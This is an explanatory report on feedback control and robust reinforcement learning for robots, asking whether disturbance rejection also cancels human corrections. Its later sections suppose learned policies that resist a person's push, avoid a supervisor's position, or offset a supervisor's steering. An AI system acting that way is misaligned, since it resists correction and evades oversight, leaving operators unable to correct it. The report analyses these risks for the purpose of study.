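# Disturbance rejection and human correction: do robust controllers and policies also cancel what people do to correct them?

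## What happens when someone pushes on a machine that controls itself?

Feedback control runs a machine by measuring what it does, comparing that with what it should do, and acting on the difference. Thermostats, cruise control, aircraft autopilots and the joints of industrial robots all depend on it. Much of its value comes from disturbance rejection, the ability to hold a temperature, speed or position nearly steady against outside influences, such as an open window or a headwind, that nobody predicted and no sensor measures directly. Engineers can now also produce this ability with machine learning, by training a simulated robot until it keeps its footing when shoved.

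A person may bump into a robot by accident or push it on purpose because it is doing something wrong. Whatever cancels the effect of a gust of wind on the robot may also cancel the effect of a push meant to correct it.

### The feedback loop

The plant is the physical system under control, such as an arm, a car or an aircraft. The controller is the rule, now usually software, that turns measurements into commands to the plant. The reference *r*, also called the setpoint, is the value or motion the controller has to achieve, and *x* is the value the sensors report. The error is the difference between them, *e* = *r* − *x*. The controller uses the error to compute a command *u*, which a motor or other actuator applies to the plant. The plant moves, the sensors measure *x* again, and the cycle repeats many times a second. The disturbance *d* is the outside influences that also move the plant.

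The reference *r* and the disturbance *d* both come from outside the loop. The reference enters at the controller, which subtracts the measurement from it, while the disturbance enters at the plant, where it adds to whatever the motor is doing. In a car on cruise control, the driver sets *r* to 100 km/h. If a hill slows the car to 97 km/h, the error becomes 3 km/h and the controller opens the throttle. The controller doesn't measure the hill itself, so a headwind or a heavy trailer that slowed the car by the same 3 km/h would produce the same initial response.

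A designer therefore wants *x* to follow *r* closely and hardly respond to *d*. *Disturbance Signals in Feedback Control Systems*, a section of a control textbook, describes disturbances as "unwanted inputs" that increase the error. Its examples are wind gusts that twist the antenna dish of a tracking radar and waves that strike the foil of a hydrofoil boat. The word "unwanted" raises the question of who doesn't want the input, which doesn't come up with wind and waves because nobody objects to cancelling them.

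### A hand on the arm

Consider a robot arm that slides along one horizontal line, so that gravity plays no part. Its controller uses the rule

*u* = *K*(*r* − *x*),

which makes the motor behave like a spring stretched between the arm and the reference. The constant *K* is the stiffness, the force needed to displace the arm by a given distance, in newtons per metre. Now a hand pushes on the arm with a steady force *d*. If the arm has mass *m* and friction *b*, Newton's second law gives

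*m* × acceleration = *K*(*r* − *x*) − *b* × velocity + *d*.

Once the arm has come to rest, acceleration and velocity are both zero. What remains is *K*(*r* − *x*) + *d* = 0, or

*x* = *r* + *d*/*K*.

The two outside signals fare very differently in this last line. The reference passes through at full size whatever the stiffness, so that moving *r* by 10 cm moves the arm by 10 cm. The hand's force arrives divided by *K*. Suppose that the hand pushes with 10 N, roughly the weight of a litre of water. At *K* = 500 N/m the arm gives way by 2 cm, and at *K* = 40 N/m it gives way by 25 cm. When the hand lets go, *d* drops to zero and the arm returns to *r* in either case. (A controller with integral action, which also responds to error that has built up over time, would bring the arm back to *r* while the hand was still pushing.)

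These stiffness values are realistic for current humanoid robots. In *SoftMimic*, Margolis, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied forces to the hands of a standing simulated humanoid and measured how far the hands moved. A controller trained in the usual way, to copy a recorded motion as exactly as possible, had a stiffness of about 550 N/m. They also calculated the useful range of stiffness, given the noise in the robot's estimates. If the robot's estimate of an outside force is off by 4 N and its hand must be within 10 cm of the right place, the stiffness has to exceed 4/0.10 = 40 N/m. A similar calculation, with a position error of 1 cm and a force tolerance of 10 N, gives an upper limit of 1,000 N/m.

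The hand might instead belong to a bystander who sees that the arm is about to hit a child. The reference is moving along the line at 10 cm per second and will soon pass through the spot where the child is. The bystander grabs the arm and stops it. After three seconds, the reference is 30 cm ahead of the arm. With a stiffness of 40 N/m, the motor presses against her with 12 N, which she can easily withstand. With a stiffness of 500 N/m, it presses with 150 N, about the weight of a 15 kg load, and the force rises by 50 N every second she holds on. If she lets go, the arm moves toward the reference again.

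The equation has not changed. The symbol *d* is a force in newtons and does not include who is pushing or why. The error is the controller's only measure of how well the arm is performing. It was close to zero while the arm travelled smoothly towards the child, and it began to grow when the bystander intervened.

She would have done better to change *r*. A stop command or a new target position enters the loop at the controller, and the loop would then follow it as precisely as it had resisted her push. Her push entered the loop where disturbances do, which is also the place that a person standing next to a moving arm can reach.

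Even designs meant for safe physical contact with people often don't distinguish a person's push from other contact. *GentleHumanoid* (2025), a method for training humanoids to be gentle in contact, models the shoulders, elbows and hands as points subject to two forces. A driving force pulls each point towards its target motion, and an interaction force covers contact with both people and objects. The robot is meant to yield to the interaction force, which makes it much safer to touch, but the model represents a push from a parent in the same way as contact with a sofa.

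Making a robot compliant also doesn't change its objective. Robohub's *Learning robot objectives from physical human interaction* (2018) discusses a robot that is about to spill a drink when someone takes hold of its arm. Under impedance control, a standard method that makes a robot behave like a spring around its planned path, the arm lets the person move it. Once the person lets go, it returns to the plan and goes on spilling. The article attributes this to the assumption that the robot's objective is correct, which makes any push an interruption. It proposes using the push as evidence about what the objective should have been. A machine may thus yield a long way to a person and still discard the correction, which a measurement of its stiffness would not show.

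### Policies trained in simulation

A single spring-like formula will not make a humanoid robot walk. Many recent controllers for these robots come from reinforcement learning, a form of machine learning by trial and error. The learned rule for choosing actions from observations is called the policy. After each action, the training program scores the result using a formula the designers wrote. This score is called the reward. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected total reward over a trial run, usually with later rewards counting for less.

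Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CompliantBot*, trained policies of this kind for the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 controlled joints. Fifty times a second, the policy receives the task command and recent readings from the robot's own sensors, and outputs a target position for each joint. An ordinary feedback controller at the joint then drives it towards that target, so the learned policy sits on top of many small loops like the one in the arm. Each reward counts 0.99 times as much as one a step earlier, so a reward one second away keeps about 60% of its weight. For motion tracking, they ran 4,096 simulated robots in parallel through 10,000 rounds of 24 steps, or about 980 million steps in total. Simulation makes this much training practical, since a single robot would need about 228 days of continuous operation to complete it and would fall many times early on.

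The parts of the feedback loop have counterparts here. The task command, which may be a walking speed or a recorded human motion to copy, corresponds to *r*. A reward that shrinks as the robot strays from the command serves much the same purpose as the error. Outside forces enter the simulated physics just as *d* enters the plant, and in the work of Li and colleagues the policy receives no direct measurement of them.

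How such a policy responds to a push depends mostly on what the designers rewarded. Margolis and colleagues warn that soft joints do not guarantee a soft robot. In their experience the reward and the training data matter most, because a policy can shift its joint targets to resist a force even when the joints are fairly soft. Rewards for accurate tracking are common, and Li and colleagues observe that recent humanoid controllers largely treat external effects as disturbances to reject, although a person sharing the robot's space might guide it by the wrist, steady its torso or redirect it with a gentle pull. *CEER2* (2026), which describes another controller with adjustable stiffness, notes that accurate tracking alone does not determine how a humanoid should respond to people who touch it.

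Benchmarks can reward policies for resisting outside forces. *ThorArena* (2026) tests how accurately humanoids keep to a motion while such forces act on them. One policy in the comparison, SONIC, tended to give way to the forces and keep its balance, which made its tracking less precise. This is a sensible way to score a robot that has to carry water or push a heavy load, but a bystander who wanted the robot to stop might prefer the policy with the worse tracking score.

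### Corrections and disturbances

In this report, a disturbance is an outside input that moves the plant away from the reference and that the controller is designed to cancel. A correction is an input a person uses to try to change what the machine is doing because they think it is wrong. A correction that replaces the machine's command with another is an override.

An input can be both a disturbance and a correction, because the first depends on what the designer decided beforehand and the second on what a person is trying to do at the time. The bystander's push on the arm is both, and so is the hand that tries to save the drink.

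This overlap raises the question of whether generic robustness, the ability to withstand outside forces whatever their source, would also cancel human corrections. For the arm, the answer depends on stiffness, since a soft arm gives way to a modest push and a stiff one hardly moves. It is less clear how a policy would respond if it were trained on millions of random shoves but none that a person gave for a reason. A second question is what makes an input a correction. A stumbling passer-by and an alarmed parent may push equally hard in the same direction, so force alone cannot distinguish a correction, and any workable criterion has to use something besides *d*.

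Both questions also bear on the idea in AI safety that it may be wise to build some advanced AI systems with no knowledge of people. Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, argue for more research in this direction. They imagine an AI that designs a city's transit system. If the AI has a detailed model of what humans approve of, its design may look good to human inspectors without being good. If it has no such model, the inspectors' approval is better evidence that the design is good. They add that a good psychological model of people makes it much easier to manipulate them or hide activity from them. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, considers a version he calls STEM AI, which would work only on problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. He agrees that such a system would be less able to trick people, but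 thinks the most capable systems of this type would probably still end up with goals that conflict with those of humans.

The hoped-for benefit of these proposals comes largely from what a system cannot do without a model of people, but a system can resist a push without one. The arm has no model of the bystander, yet it presses against her with 150 N. An AI without any concept of people might be unable to deceive its operators but might still counteract their corrections, as it would anything else that moved it off its target. How far that worry extends beyond robot arms depends on what the system's training rewards it for withstanding, and on whether its operators can change the reference or can only push.

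## How does a feedback controller cancel a force without knowing its source?

With the spring-like rule *u* = *K*(*r* − *x*), a steady push *d* moves the arm by *d*/*K* for as long as the push lasts. Engineers often want to remove this offset, or at least guarantee a limit on it. The main methods use the plant's measured motion, so they need neither a force sensor nor information about what is pushing.

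### Integral action

The commonest method adds a second term to the command, proportional to the error that has built up over time:

*u*(*t*) = *K* *e*(*t*) + *k*ᵢ ∫ *e*(*t*) *dt*.

This is proportional-integral (PI) control. Adding a third term, which responds to how fast the error is changing, makes it PID control. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2020) quotes a survey of more than eleven thousand controllers in refining, chemicals and paper, in which 97% of the regulatory controllers used PID. The book also describes early controllers, which had a constant offset, the "reset value", that people adjusted by hand until the error went away. The integral term makes that adjustment automatically.

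Their proof that it works is short. Suppose that someone pushes the arm with a constant force *d* and that the arm eventually settles, with a constant error *e*₀ and a constant command *u*₀. If *e*₀ were anything other than zero, the integral would go on growing and the command could not be constant. So *e*₀ = 0. With the arm at rest, Newton's law leaves *u*₀ + *d* = 0, and therefore

*u*₀ = −*d*.

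The first step requires the system to settle, but the plant can be nonlinear or change over time. Boyd warns in *Integral action* that too large an integral gain *k*ᵢ causes oscillation or instability.

If the stiff arm (*K* = 500 N/m) is given an integral gain of 100 N/(m s), a 10 N push still moves it by 2 cm at first, as before. The arm then moves slowly back towards the reference while the hand is still pushing, covering about 63% of the distance in the first five seconds. Once it is back, the command is exactly −10 N, which is an accurate measurement of the push even though the arm has no force sensor.

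A person who holds the arm in place has a harder time, because the force against her keeps growing. Suppose the reference has stopped moving and the bystander is holding the arm 10 cm short of it. At first she feels 50 N, all from the proportional term. The integral term adds 10 N every second, so after ten seconds she is holding back 150 N. As Boyd points out, a constant error produces a constant reaction from a proportional controller and a growing one from a PI controller. The arm can settle only at the reference, so the force rises until she gives in or the motor reaches its limit.

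Letting go makes things worse, because the integral term has by then stored 100 N, which disappears only after the arm has spent enough time past the reference. If the arm is light and well damped, it overshoots the reference by about 20 cm (100 N divided by 500 N/m) and then returns slowly. Because she held it back for ten seconds, the arm travels further in the direction she was blocking than if she had left it alone.

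### Estimating the total disturbance

Integral action has to wait for error to accumulate. A disturbance observer is an algorithm that estimates the outside force sooner, by comparing the plant's motion with the motion a simple model predicts. If the arm has a mass of 5 kg and the motor pushes it with 10 N, the model predicts an acceleration of 2 m/s². If the sensors measure only 1.2 m/s², something is holding the arm back with 4 N, and the controller can add 4 N to cancel it.

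Active disturbance rejection control takes this idea furthest. Han (2009), in *From PID to Active Disturbance Rejection Control*, presents it as a combination of PID's error-driven control law with a state observer, an algorithm that estimates quantities the sensors don't measure. For the arm, the starting point is

acceleration = *f* + *b*₀*u*.

Here *b*₀ is a rough guess at how strongly the motor accelerates the arm, and *f* is everything else. A hand on the arm goes into *f*, and so do friction, an unexpected payload and any mistake in *b*₀. Engineers call *f* the total disturbance. The observer estimates it with three equations, in which a prime marks a rate of change:

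*z*₁′ = *z*₂ + *β*₁(*x* − *z*₁)

*z*₂′ = *z*₃ + *b*₀*u* + *β*₂(*x* − *z*₁)

*z*₃′ = *β*₃(*x* − *z*₁)

The first two lines run a small simulation of the arm, with *z*₁ as its position and *z*₂ as its velocity. The difference *x* − *z*₁ is the gap between the real arm and the simulated one. The last line raises or lowers *z*₃, the estimate of *f*, until that gap closes. The controller then sends the motor

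*u* = (*u*₀ − *z*₃)/*b*₀,

where *u*₀ is now the acceleration that ordinary feedback would ask for. Putting this into the first equation gives an acceleration of *u*₀ + *f* − *z*₃. When *z*₃ is close to *f*, the arm moves almost as if nothing outside were acting on it.

The observer treats outside disturbances and modelling errors jointly by design. *A Simulative Study on Active Disturbance Rejection Control* (Herbst, 2013) explains that the designer therefore needs only a very coarse model of the process, which makes the method attractive to practitioners. Its uses range from power electronics to superconducting cavities. *The Problem of the Modeling Uncertainties* (Patelski, 2023) describes the observer's output as an estimate of the difference between the real plant and its assumed nominal model. A worn bearing and a person pushing on the machine both contribute to that difference, and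 the observer does not separate them.

The observer's practical advantage is that it responds quickly. The constants *β*₁, *β*₂ and *β*₃ set how fast the estimate catches up, and with fairly ordinary values (150, 7,500 and 125,000), *z*₃ reaches 90% of a sudden push in about a tenth of a second. This speed also makes the arm much harder to hold. While the bystander keeps it still, the observer estimates an outside force that exactly balances the motor. The controller raises its command to overcome that force, so she has to hold harder, and the estimate rises again. With the same stiffness and 10 cm error, the force climbs by more than 800 N per second, compared with 10 N per second under the PI controller.

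### Planning for the worst disturbance

Integral action and active disturbance rejection control both cancel a constant push exactly and a changing one approximately. H-infinity control offers a different kind of assurance, a limit on how much harm any disturbance of a given size can do. The "energy" of a signal in this theory is the integral of its square over time. The designer picks a quantity *q* to keep small, usually a mixture of error and motor effort, and looks for a controller that guarantees

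∫ *q*² *dt* ≤ *γ*² ∫ *d*² *dt*

for every disturbance *d* of finite energy, when the plant starts at rest. The smaller *γ* is, the stronger the guarantee.

The original formulation was in terms of frequencies and was hard to solve. Hespanha, in *Disturbance Attenuation for Linear Systems Optimal Solutions and Nonlinear Control*, recounts how this difficulty led Glover and Doyle to time-domain solutions, and how Başar then connected the problem with game theory. Başar and Bernhard's textbook, *H-Optimal Control and Related Minimax Design Problems*, treats the controller as a player who minimises a cost and the disturbance as an opponent who maximises it. De Souza, Shaked and Fu (1995) describe the opponent as nature, free to pick the worst possible disturbance. Rawlings and Mannini (2025), in *Optimal feedback solutions to the disturbance attenuation regulator*, contrast ordinary optimal control,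 where *u* is chosen to minimise a cost, with the game, where the controller minimises the largest cost that a disturbance of limited size can cause.

A small case shows what the opponent does. Let a cart's velocity be *u* + *d*, let its target be *x* = 0, and let the two sides play over

∫ (*x*² + *u*² − *γ*²*d*²) *dt*,

the controller trying to make this small and the disturbance trying to make it large. The standard method of solution gives

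*u* = −*px* and *d* = *px*/*γ*², with *p* = 1/√(1 − 1/*γ*²).

Without an opponent (*γ* infinite), the best gain *p* is 1. Requiring *γ* = 1.1 raises it to 2.4, and no controller achieves *γ* = 1 or less. A stricter guarantee (a smaller *γ*) therefore requires a controller that pushes back harder.

The worst disturbance, *d* = *px*/*γ*², always pushes the cart further in the direction in which it is already off target, and pushes harder the further off it is. A gust of wind would do this only by accident. A person holding a machine back does something very like it on purpose: the bystander's push pointed away from the moving reference the whole time and grew as the error grew. So the imaginary opponent in H-infinity design may look more like a determined human corrector than like weather. (Adversarial training, in which a second learner plays the opponent, is the counterpart in reinforcement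 learning.)

### What a controller has to contain

A PI controller that completely removes a constant push will still leave some error when the push keeps changing. If it cancelled the changing push perfectly, the error would be zero and the controller would have no input, yet it would still have to output exactly −*d*(*t*). It could do that only if it could generate the signal by itself.

A proportional controller outputs zero when the error is zero, so it can't hold off even a steady push without leaving some error. When the error is zero, an integrator keeps its last output, so it can generate any constant but not a sine wave. If the arm is bolted to a ship's deck that shakes twice a second, the controller can cancel the shaking completely only if it contains an oscillator that keeps running at 2 Hz when the error is zero. The error adjusts the size and timing of the oscillation, but the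 designer has to supply the frequency. The controller needs a part that obeys the same equation as the disturbance *d*, which is *d*′ = 0 for a constant and *d*″ = −*ω*²*d* for a sine wave of angular frequency *ω*.

This is the internal model principle, which Wonham and Francis (1976), in *The internal model principle of control theory*, established for linear systems. One direction takes a few lines of algebra, which the lecture notes *Internal Model Principle and Repetitive Control* set out. The Laplace transform turns differential equations into fractions of polynomials. Write the plant as *B*ₚ/*A*ₚ, the controller as *B*꜀/*A*꜀ and the disturbance as *N*/*M*. The error due to the disturbance is then

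*E* = −*B*ₚ*A*꜀*N* / [(*A*ₚ*A*꜀ + *B*ₚ*B*꜀)*M*].

The polynomial *M* describes the part of the disturbance that does not decay. It is *s* for a constant disturbance and *s*² + *ω*² for a sine wave. If *A*꜀ contains *M* as a factor, that factor cancels *M*, and in a stable loop the remaining response decays to zero.

Showing that an internal model is necessary is harder than showing that it is sufficient. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, states that if regulation stays perfect when the system's parameters change somewhat, the controller must use error feedback and contain an internal model. He adds that feedback alone needs high gain to shrink the error, whereas feedback with an internal model brings it to exactly zero at moderate gain.

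The requirement about changing parameters is essential. In *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model*, Sontag points out that a system whose output is zero whatever happens to it, such as an arm welded to its rail, regulates perfectly but contains no generator of any signal. Sontag replaces the robustness condition with a requirement that the output register sudden changes in the input, and calls the internal model principle a "mold" for many possible theorems.

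Later work adds further qualifications. According to *Robust Regulation of MIMO systems* (2017), the necessity proof uses only reference signals, and the condition may be stronger than necessary when the controller has only to reject disturbances, with no reference to follow. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) notes that many control strategies violate the principle's assumption about error feedback. It also treats the "model" as a correspondence between two systems that a designer or theorist describes from outside, so the controller need not contain a separate part that is the model.

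Even in its strictest form, the principle requires a model only of the signal's shape. The integrator in the PI controller models only the equation *d*′ = 0, which describes a constant disturbance. The steady force of a person leaning on the arm satisfies that equation, and so does the weight of a sandbag. The controller needs no variable for where the person is standing or what she wants, and adding one would not make it cancel a constant push more completely. Wonham writes that the principle represents "only a primitive 'intelligence'".

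Sepulchre, Cecconi and colleagues (2025), in *Regulation without calibration*, note that an integrator needs no calibration because it can generate every constant. The simplest integrator entirely removes only constant forces, but these include a steady lean, which is often how a person tries to make a machine move over. For richer signals, the controller needs an exact replica of the process that generates them, which Sepulchre and colleagues call unrealistic in practice, and controllers that learn the replica as they go tend to lose robustness. People don't push according to a fixed differential equation, so a controller can't exactly cancel everything a person might do, though it can frustrate them without doing so.

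### The good regulator theorem

The famous title of Conant and Ashby's 1970 paper, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, seems to contradict this. They claimed to prove that regulation requires modelling. If a controller had to model whatever it cancels, one without a model of people could not cancel what people do.

Their theorem is much weaker than the title suggests. It concerns a regulator that chooses an action *R* in response to an event *S* in the rest of the system. The action and the event together determine an outcome *Z*. They define regulation as successful when the entropy of *Z*, a measure of its unpredictability, is as low as possible. They then prove that the simplest of the optimal regulators always responds to the same event with the same action, which makes its behavior a mapping *h* from *S* to *R*.

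If a driver crossing a windy bridge sometimes steers left and sometimes right in the same wind, with different results, favouring one of the two makes the outcome more predictable. An optimal driver therefore mixes responses only where they lead to the same outcome, so she can keep just one response for each wind without changing the outcome. The resulting table of winds and responses is the "model". It can be very simple, with the same entry in every row if the same steering is best in every wind. Success is also defined oddly, as minimal entropy in the outcomes, which a driver would achieve by always ending up in the same ditch.

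Conant and Ashby conceded part of this, writing that some optimal regulators are not models but that those are all "unnecessarily complex". In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) conclude that Conant and Ashby's paper does not strictly show what its title claims, as Baez and Wentworth had noted in earlier blog posts. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) mentions criticism of the theorem's loose definitions of "model" and "goodness", and *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) considers its premises highly unlikely to hold in real settings. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) still takes the theorem in its strong form, as showing that effective regulation requires an internal model, and counts a thermostat as containing a model of room temperature.

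Virgo and colleagues offer a replacement. They call an agent a good regulator if, from some set of starting states, the agent and its environment together stay within a "good set" indefinitely, as when a thermostat keeps a room between 19 and 25 °C. They prove that an observer can always interpret such an agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them from sensor readings. But the interpretation is the observer's, and the beliefs may be trivial. This version covers far more systems than the original, but it requires so little of a "model" that it gives no reason to expect a regulator to represent the people around it.

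Conant and Ashby's 1970 paper also describes what a controller loses by not knowing causes. A cow's brain raises heat production after its blood has cooled. Its skin senses cold air directly, so the cow can also respond before its blood cools. Conant and Ashby call the first kind of regulation error-controlled and regard it as primitive, because some variation always gets through. The feedback controllers above are of this kind. They can eliminate the lasting effect of a push, but the arm has to move a little before they respond.

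### Why no controller rejects everything

Feedback also has a limit that better estimation cannot remove. Engineers express it with the sensitivity function

*S* = 1/(1 + *PC*),

where *P* and *C* now stand for the responses of the plant and the controller at a given frequency. Its magnitude |*S*| compares the effect of a disturbance with feedback to its effect without. At |*S*| = 0.1, feedback reduces the effect to a tenth. At |*S*| = 2 it doubles it. Integral action makes |*S*| zero at zero frequency, which is another way of stating that a constant push has no lasting effect.

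In the 1940s Hendrik Bode, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, found that the gains and losses balance. For a stable loop,

∫ ln |*S*(*jω*)| *dω* = 0,

taken over all frequencies *ω* from zero to infinity. The logarithm is negative where feedback helps and positive where it hurts, so the areas have to be equal. Chen, in *Principles of feedback design*, gives the condition for this: the loop's response must fall off fast enough at high frequencies. Mechanical systems usually meet it, because a motor typically applies a force while the sensor measures a position or speed.

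Suppose a designer wants to cut disturbances to a tenth of their size at every frequency below 1 Hz. If the hardware responds predictably up to 5 Hz, the controller must amplify disturbances between 1 and 5 Hz by about 1.8 times, assuming the amplification is spread evenly. If the hardware is reliable only up to 2 Hz, the controller must amplify disturbances between 1 and 2 Hz ten times. Stein (2003), an engineer at Honeywell, proposed calling the conserved quantity "dirt" and compared the control designer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt but never get rid of it. He criticised colleagues who thought they could spread it thinly over an infinite range of high frequencies, since real hardware always has a finite available bandwidth.

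For an unstable plant, the integral equals π times the sum of the rates at which the plant's unstable motions grow, so even the best controller amplifies disturbances more than it suppresses them. Stein's example is a broomstick balanced on a hand. A shorter stick falls faster, and a person can correct its motion only up to about 2 Hz. By his formula, the best a person can do over that range still amplifies disturbances about 2.2 times with a one-metre stick and about 7.5 times with a 15 cm one, which is why nobody can balance a pencil. A standing humanoid robot is an unstable plant of the same general type, although its motors and sensors react much faster than a human arm.

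Designers usually make the controller suppress low-frequency disturbances most strongly, because loads, slopes and steady winds change slowly. A bystander's steady pull also changes slowly, so the controller suppresses it strongly too. If she shook the arm at a frequency where |*S*| exceeds 1, she would move it more than if the controller were switched off, but shaking it would not give her a good way to steer it away from the child.

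## How does reinforcement learning produce the same ability?

An engineer can make an arm cancel a steady push by writing an integrator into its controller. For a learned policy, designers instead add disturbances to the simulator, and training reinforces whatever behaviour earns reward despite them. Designers can draw the disturbances at random, train a second learner to choose them, or let that learner replace some of the robot's actions.

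### Randomizing the simulator

No simulator matches a real robot exactly, so researchers use domain randomization, which means training a policy across many randomly varied simulators so that it works in conditions it has not met. In *ADAPT*, Lyu, Jia and colleagues (2026) did this for a Unitree G1. They varied the ground's friction coefficient from 0.3 to 1.2 and moved the torso's centre of mass by up to 3 cm. They also varied damping in the leg joints from half to one and a half times its normal value, and added errors of up to almost one degree to the joint sensor readings.

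Force randomization adds random pushes or pulls during training. Li and colleagues attached a virtual spring to a randomly chosen part of the simulated robot and pulled in a random direction, with the force capped at 50 N in one version. The robot first carried out its task undisturbed, was then pulled for a while, and had to continue after the pull stopped. Some trials had no pull, so that the policy kept training on the ordinary task.

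*Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations* (2022) writes the goal of domain randomization as finding the policy *π* that minimises

E[*V*^*π*(*Θ*) − *V*\*(*Θ*)],

where *Θ* is a simulator drawn at random, *V*^*π*(*Θ*) is the policy's cost in it, and *V*\*(*Θ*) is the lowest cost any policy could achieve there. Since no choice of *π* changes *V*\*, this amounts to minimising the average cost, or maximising the average reward.

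The arm with the rule *u* = *K*(*r* − *x*) shows why this produces disturbance rejection. Let training choose *K*, and let the simulator apply a different constant push *d* in each trial, with an average of zero and an average square of *σ*². Each push moves the arm by *d*/*K*, so the average squared error is *σ*²/*K*². A stiff arm also amplifies sensor noise, so suppose that the designers subtract a small penalty *λK*² from the reward. The average cost is then

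*σ*²/*K*² + *λK*²,

which is lowest when *K*⁴ = *σ*²/*λ*. Without any pushes, the best stiffness is zero. Pushes four times as strong double it.

This result depends on the pushes only through their average square, *σ*². If the designers replaced the random numbers with recordings of people steering an arm away from danger, and *σ*² stayed the same, training would produce the same stiffness.

A policy can also recover from pushes that never occurred in training, because it responds to the robot's state and not to the push itself. A tug on the left elbow may be new, but the policy receives only joint angles and speeds, and random shoves to the torso and wrists have already produced many similar readings in training. The policy was rewarded for recovering from those states. Recovery is less reliable when a push is strong enough to put the robot into a state unlike any in training.

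A policy that responds only to the current error leaves an offset of *d*/*K*. A policy with memory can do better if the push stays constant during a trial, because it can work out the size of the push from the last few commands and readings, as a disturbance observer does. Cancelling the push earns more reward on average, so training favours policies that do it, and something like a disturbance observer can emerge without anybody designing one. Chen and Hu (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, treat the simulator as a set of decision problems with unknown parameters, such as friction. They prove that under mild conditions a policy can transfer to the real world without any real-world training, and their theory also highlights the importance of memory.

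The main weakness is that designers must choose what to vary. With many continuous parameters, uniform randomization has an exponentially small chance of drawing a simulator close to the real world, so designers need good prior knowledge. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) notes that the known guarantee for uniform randomization weakens as *N*³ log *N*, where *N* is the number of candidate simulators, so doubling *N* makes the guarantee more than eight times weaker. The paper studies an alternative: first fitting the range of simulators to recordings from the real robot.

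### Training against an adversary

Random pushes are mostly easy to withstand, and a policy may rarely meet the ones that would knock it over. Adversarial training uses a second learner to find them. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, set up a game between a "protagonist", which learns the task, and an adversary, which applies forces to chosen points on its body. If *μ* is the protagonist's policy, *ν* the adversary's and *r* the reward at each step, they look for

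max over *μ*, min over *ν*, of E[Σ *r*].

The game is zero-sum: the adversary receives −*r*, so it gains exactly what the protagonist loses.

The algorithm first holds the adversary fixed and improves the protagonist over several rounds of trials. It then holds the protagonist fixed and improves the adversary, and repeats the cycle. If the adversary never changed, the protagonist could learn little beyond that one opponent's weaknesses. The designers limit how hard the adversary can push, because an unreasonably strong one would always win and the protagonist would learn nothing.

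Pinto and colleagues wanted robustness to more than pushes. They argue that errors in the simulator can count as extra forces, an idea they take from H-infinity control. For the arm this is a matter of algebra. If the simulated mass is *m* and the real arm is heavier by Δ*m*, Newton's law gives

*m* × acceleration = *u* − Δ*m* × acceleration.

A 6 kg arm accelerating at 2 m/s² moves like a 5 kg arm with a force of 2 N holding it back. A policy that has learned to overcome such forces in simulation should cope with the heavier arm.

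The researchers tested the method on five standard simulated tasks, training 50 policies per task with different random starting points. With no disturbance, the best adversarially trained policy outscored the best ordinary one on a running task called HalfCheetah (5,444 to 5,093) and on a two-legged walking task (5,854 to 5,418). On the other three tasks, its score was equal or slightly lower. The gains were clearer when conditions changed. After training at one body mass and one level of friction, the adversarially trained policies generally kept more of their reward at other values. They also did better against a new adversary trained specifically to defeat them.

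When a pole on a cart had begun to tilt, the learned adversary pushed it further in the same direction, much as H-infinity theory would predict.

Pinto and colleagues also considered giving the adversary the same controls as the protagonist, which they compare to "a driving student and driving instructor fighting for control of a dual-control car". The protagonist is learning to drive, so the instructor is presumably the adversary. They set this arrangement aside because an adversary with its own special powers can better target the protagonist's weak points. But the comparison puts a person whose job is to correct the student in the role of the opponent that the method trains a policy to defeat. A real instructor brakes because the student has misjudged something, whereas the adversary in the zero-sum game acts only to lower the student's reward, so its actions never count as evidence that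 the student should drive differently.

### When something else chooses the action

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, moved the adversary from the robot's body to its commands. This is a case of action modification, any process that makes the executed action differ from the one the policy chose. In their main version, the executed action comes from the policy *π* with probability 1 − *α* and from an adversary *π̄* with probability *α*:

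executed policy = (1 − *α*)*π* + *απ̄*.

The goal is to find the policy that earns the highest reward when "an adversary takes control and performs the worst possible action" a fraction *α* of the time. The paper compares this to someone suddenly pushing the robot. In a second version, the robot executes a mix of the policy's action *a* and the adversary's action *ā* at every step, given by (1 − *α*)*a* + *αā*. The paper compares this to a robot that is heavier or lighter than expected.

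The approach needs only the number *α*, while other robust methods need a list of possible simulators. In tests on a hopping robot, values between 0.1 and 0.15 worked best for the takeover version. On most simulated tasks, both versions did better than ordinary training when random actions replaced some of the policy's own, and often even when nothing interfered. The takeover version did worse than ordinary training at balancing a pole on a cart, possibly because an adversary with too much control makes the task impossible to learn. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) later gave an algorithm for the takeover version that needs an amount of training data of the lowest order theoretically possible.

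The equation does not require *π̄* to be hostile. It also describes a robot whose human supervisor takes over a fraction *α* of the time, with *π̄* as the supervisor's policy. But an action-robust policy is trained to maximize expected reward under the worst possible *π̄*, which sets a minimum for every *π̄*, including the supervisor's. A supervisor with a share *α* of the actions therefore cannot push the expected reward below this minimum. This is useful if the reward is right, but it limits what she can achieve if she is intervening because the reward is wrong.

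The policy may also change course in advance to avoid interference. Suppose a delivery robot can earn 10 on a short route or 9.5 on a longer one, but at one point on the short route, a single different action would end the trip with no reward. The short route is better without interference, but with *α* = 0.1 it earns only 9 on average, so the robust policy takes the longer one. This is sensible caution if the different action is a step off a ledge. But the policy would also take the longer route if the action were a turn back to the depot at a doorway where a supervisor stands, and the robot would then avoid the supervisor.

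In the mixed version, a policy can offset the interference directly. Suppose *α* = 0.1 and the other party always steers 9° to the right at a certain bend. If going straight earns the most reward, the policy should steer 1° to the left there, since 0.9 × (−1°) + 0.1 × 9° = 0.

The takeover guarantee is limited because the adversary has an independent 0.1 chance of taking control at each step. For a robot that acts 50 times a second, the probability of a takeover lasting one full second is 0.1⁵⁰, which is effectively zero. The policy therefore gets a lot of practice with momentary interference but almost none with a sustained override. Human supervisors usually keep control for seconds or minutes, and they step in when something is going wrong rather than at random.

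### Limiting the adversary

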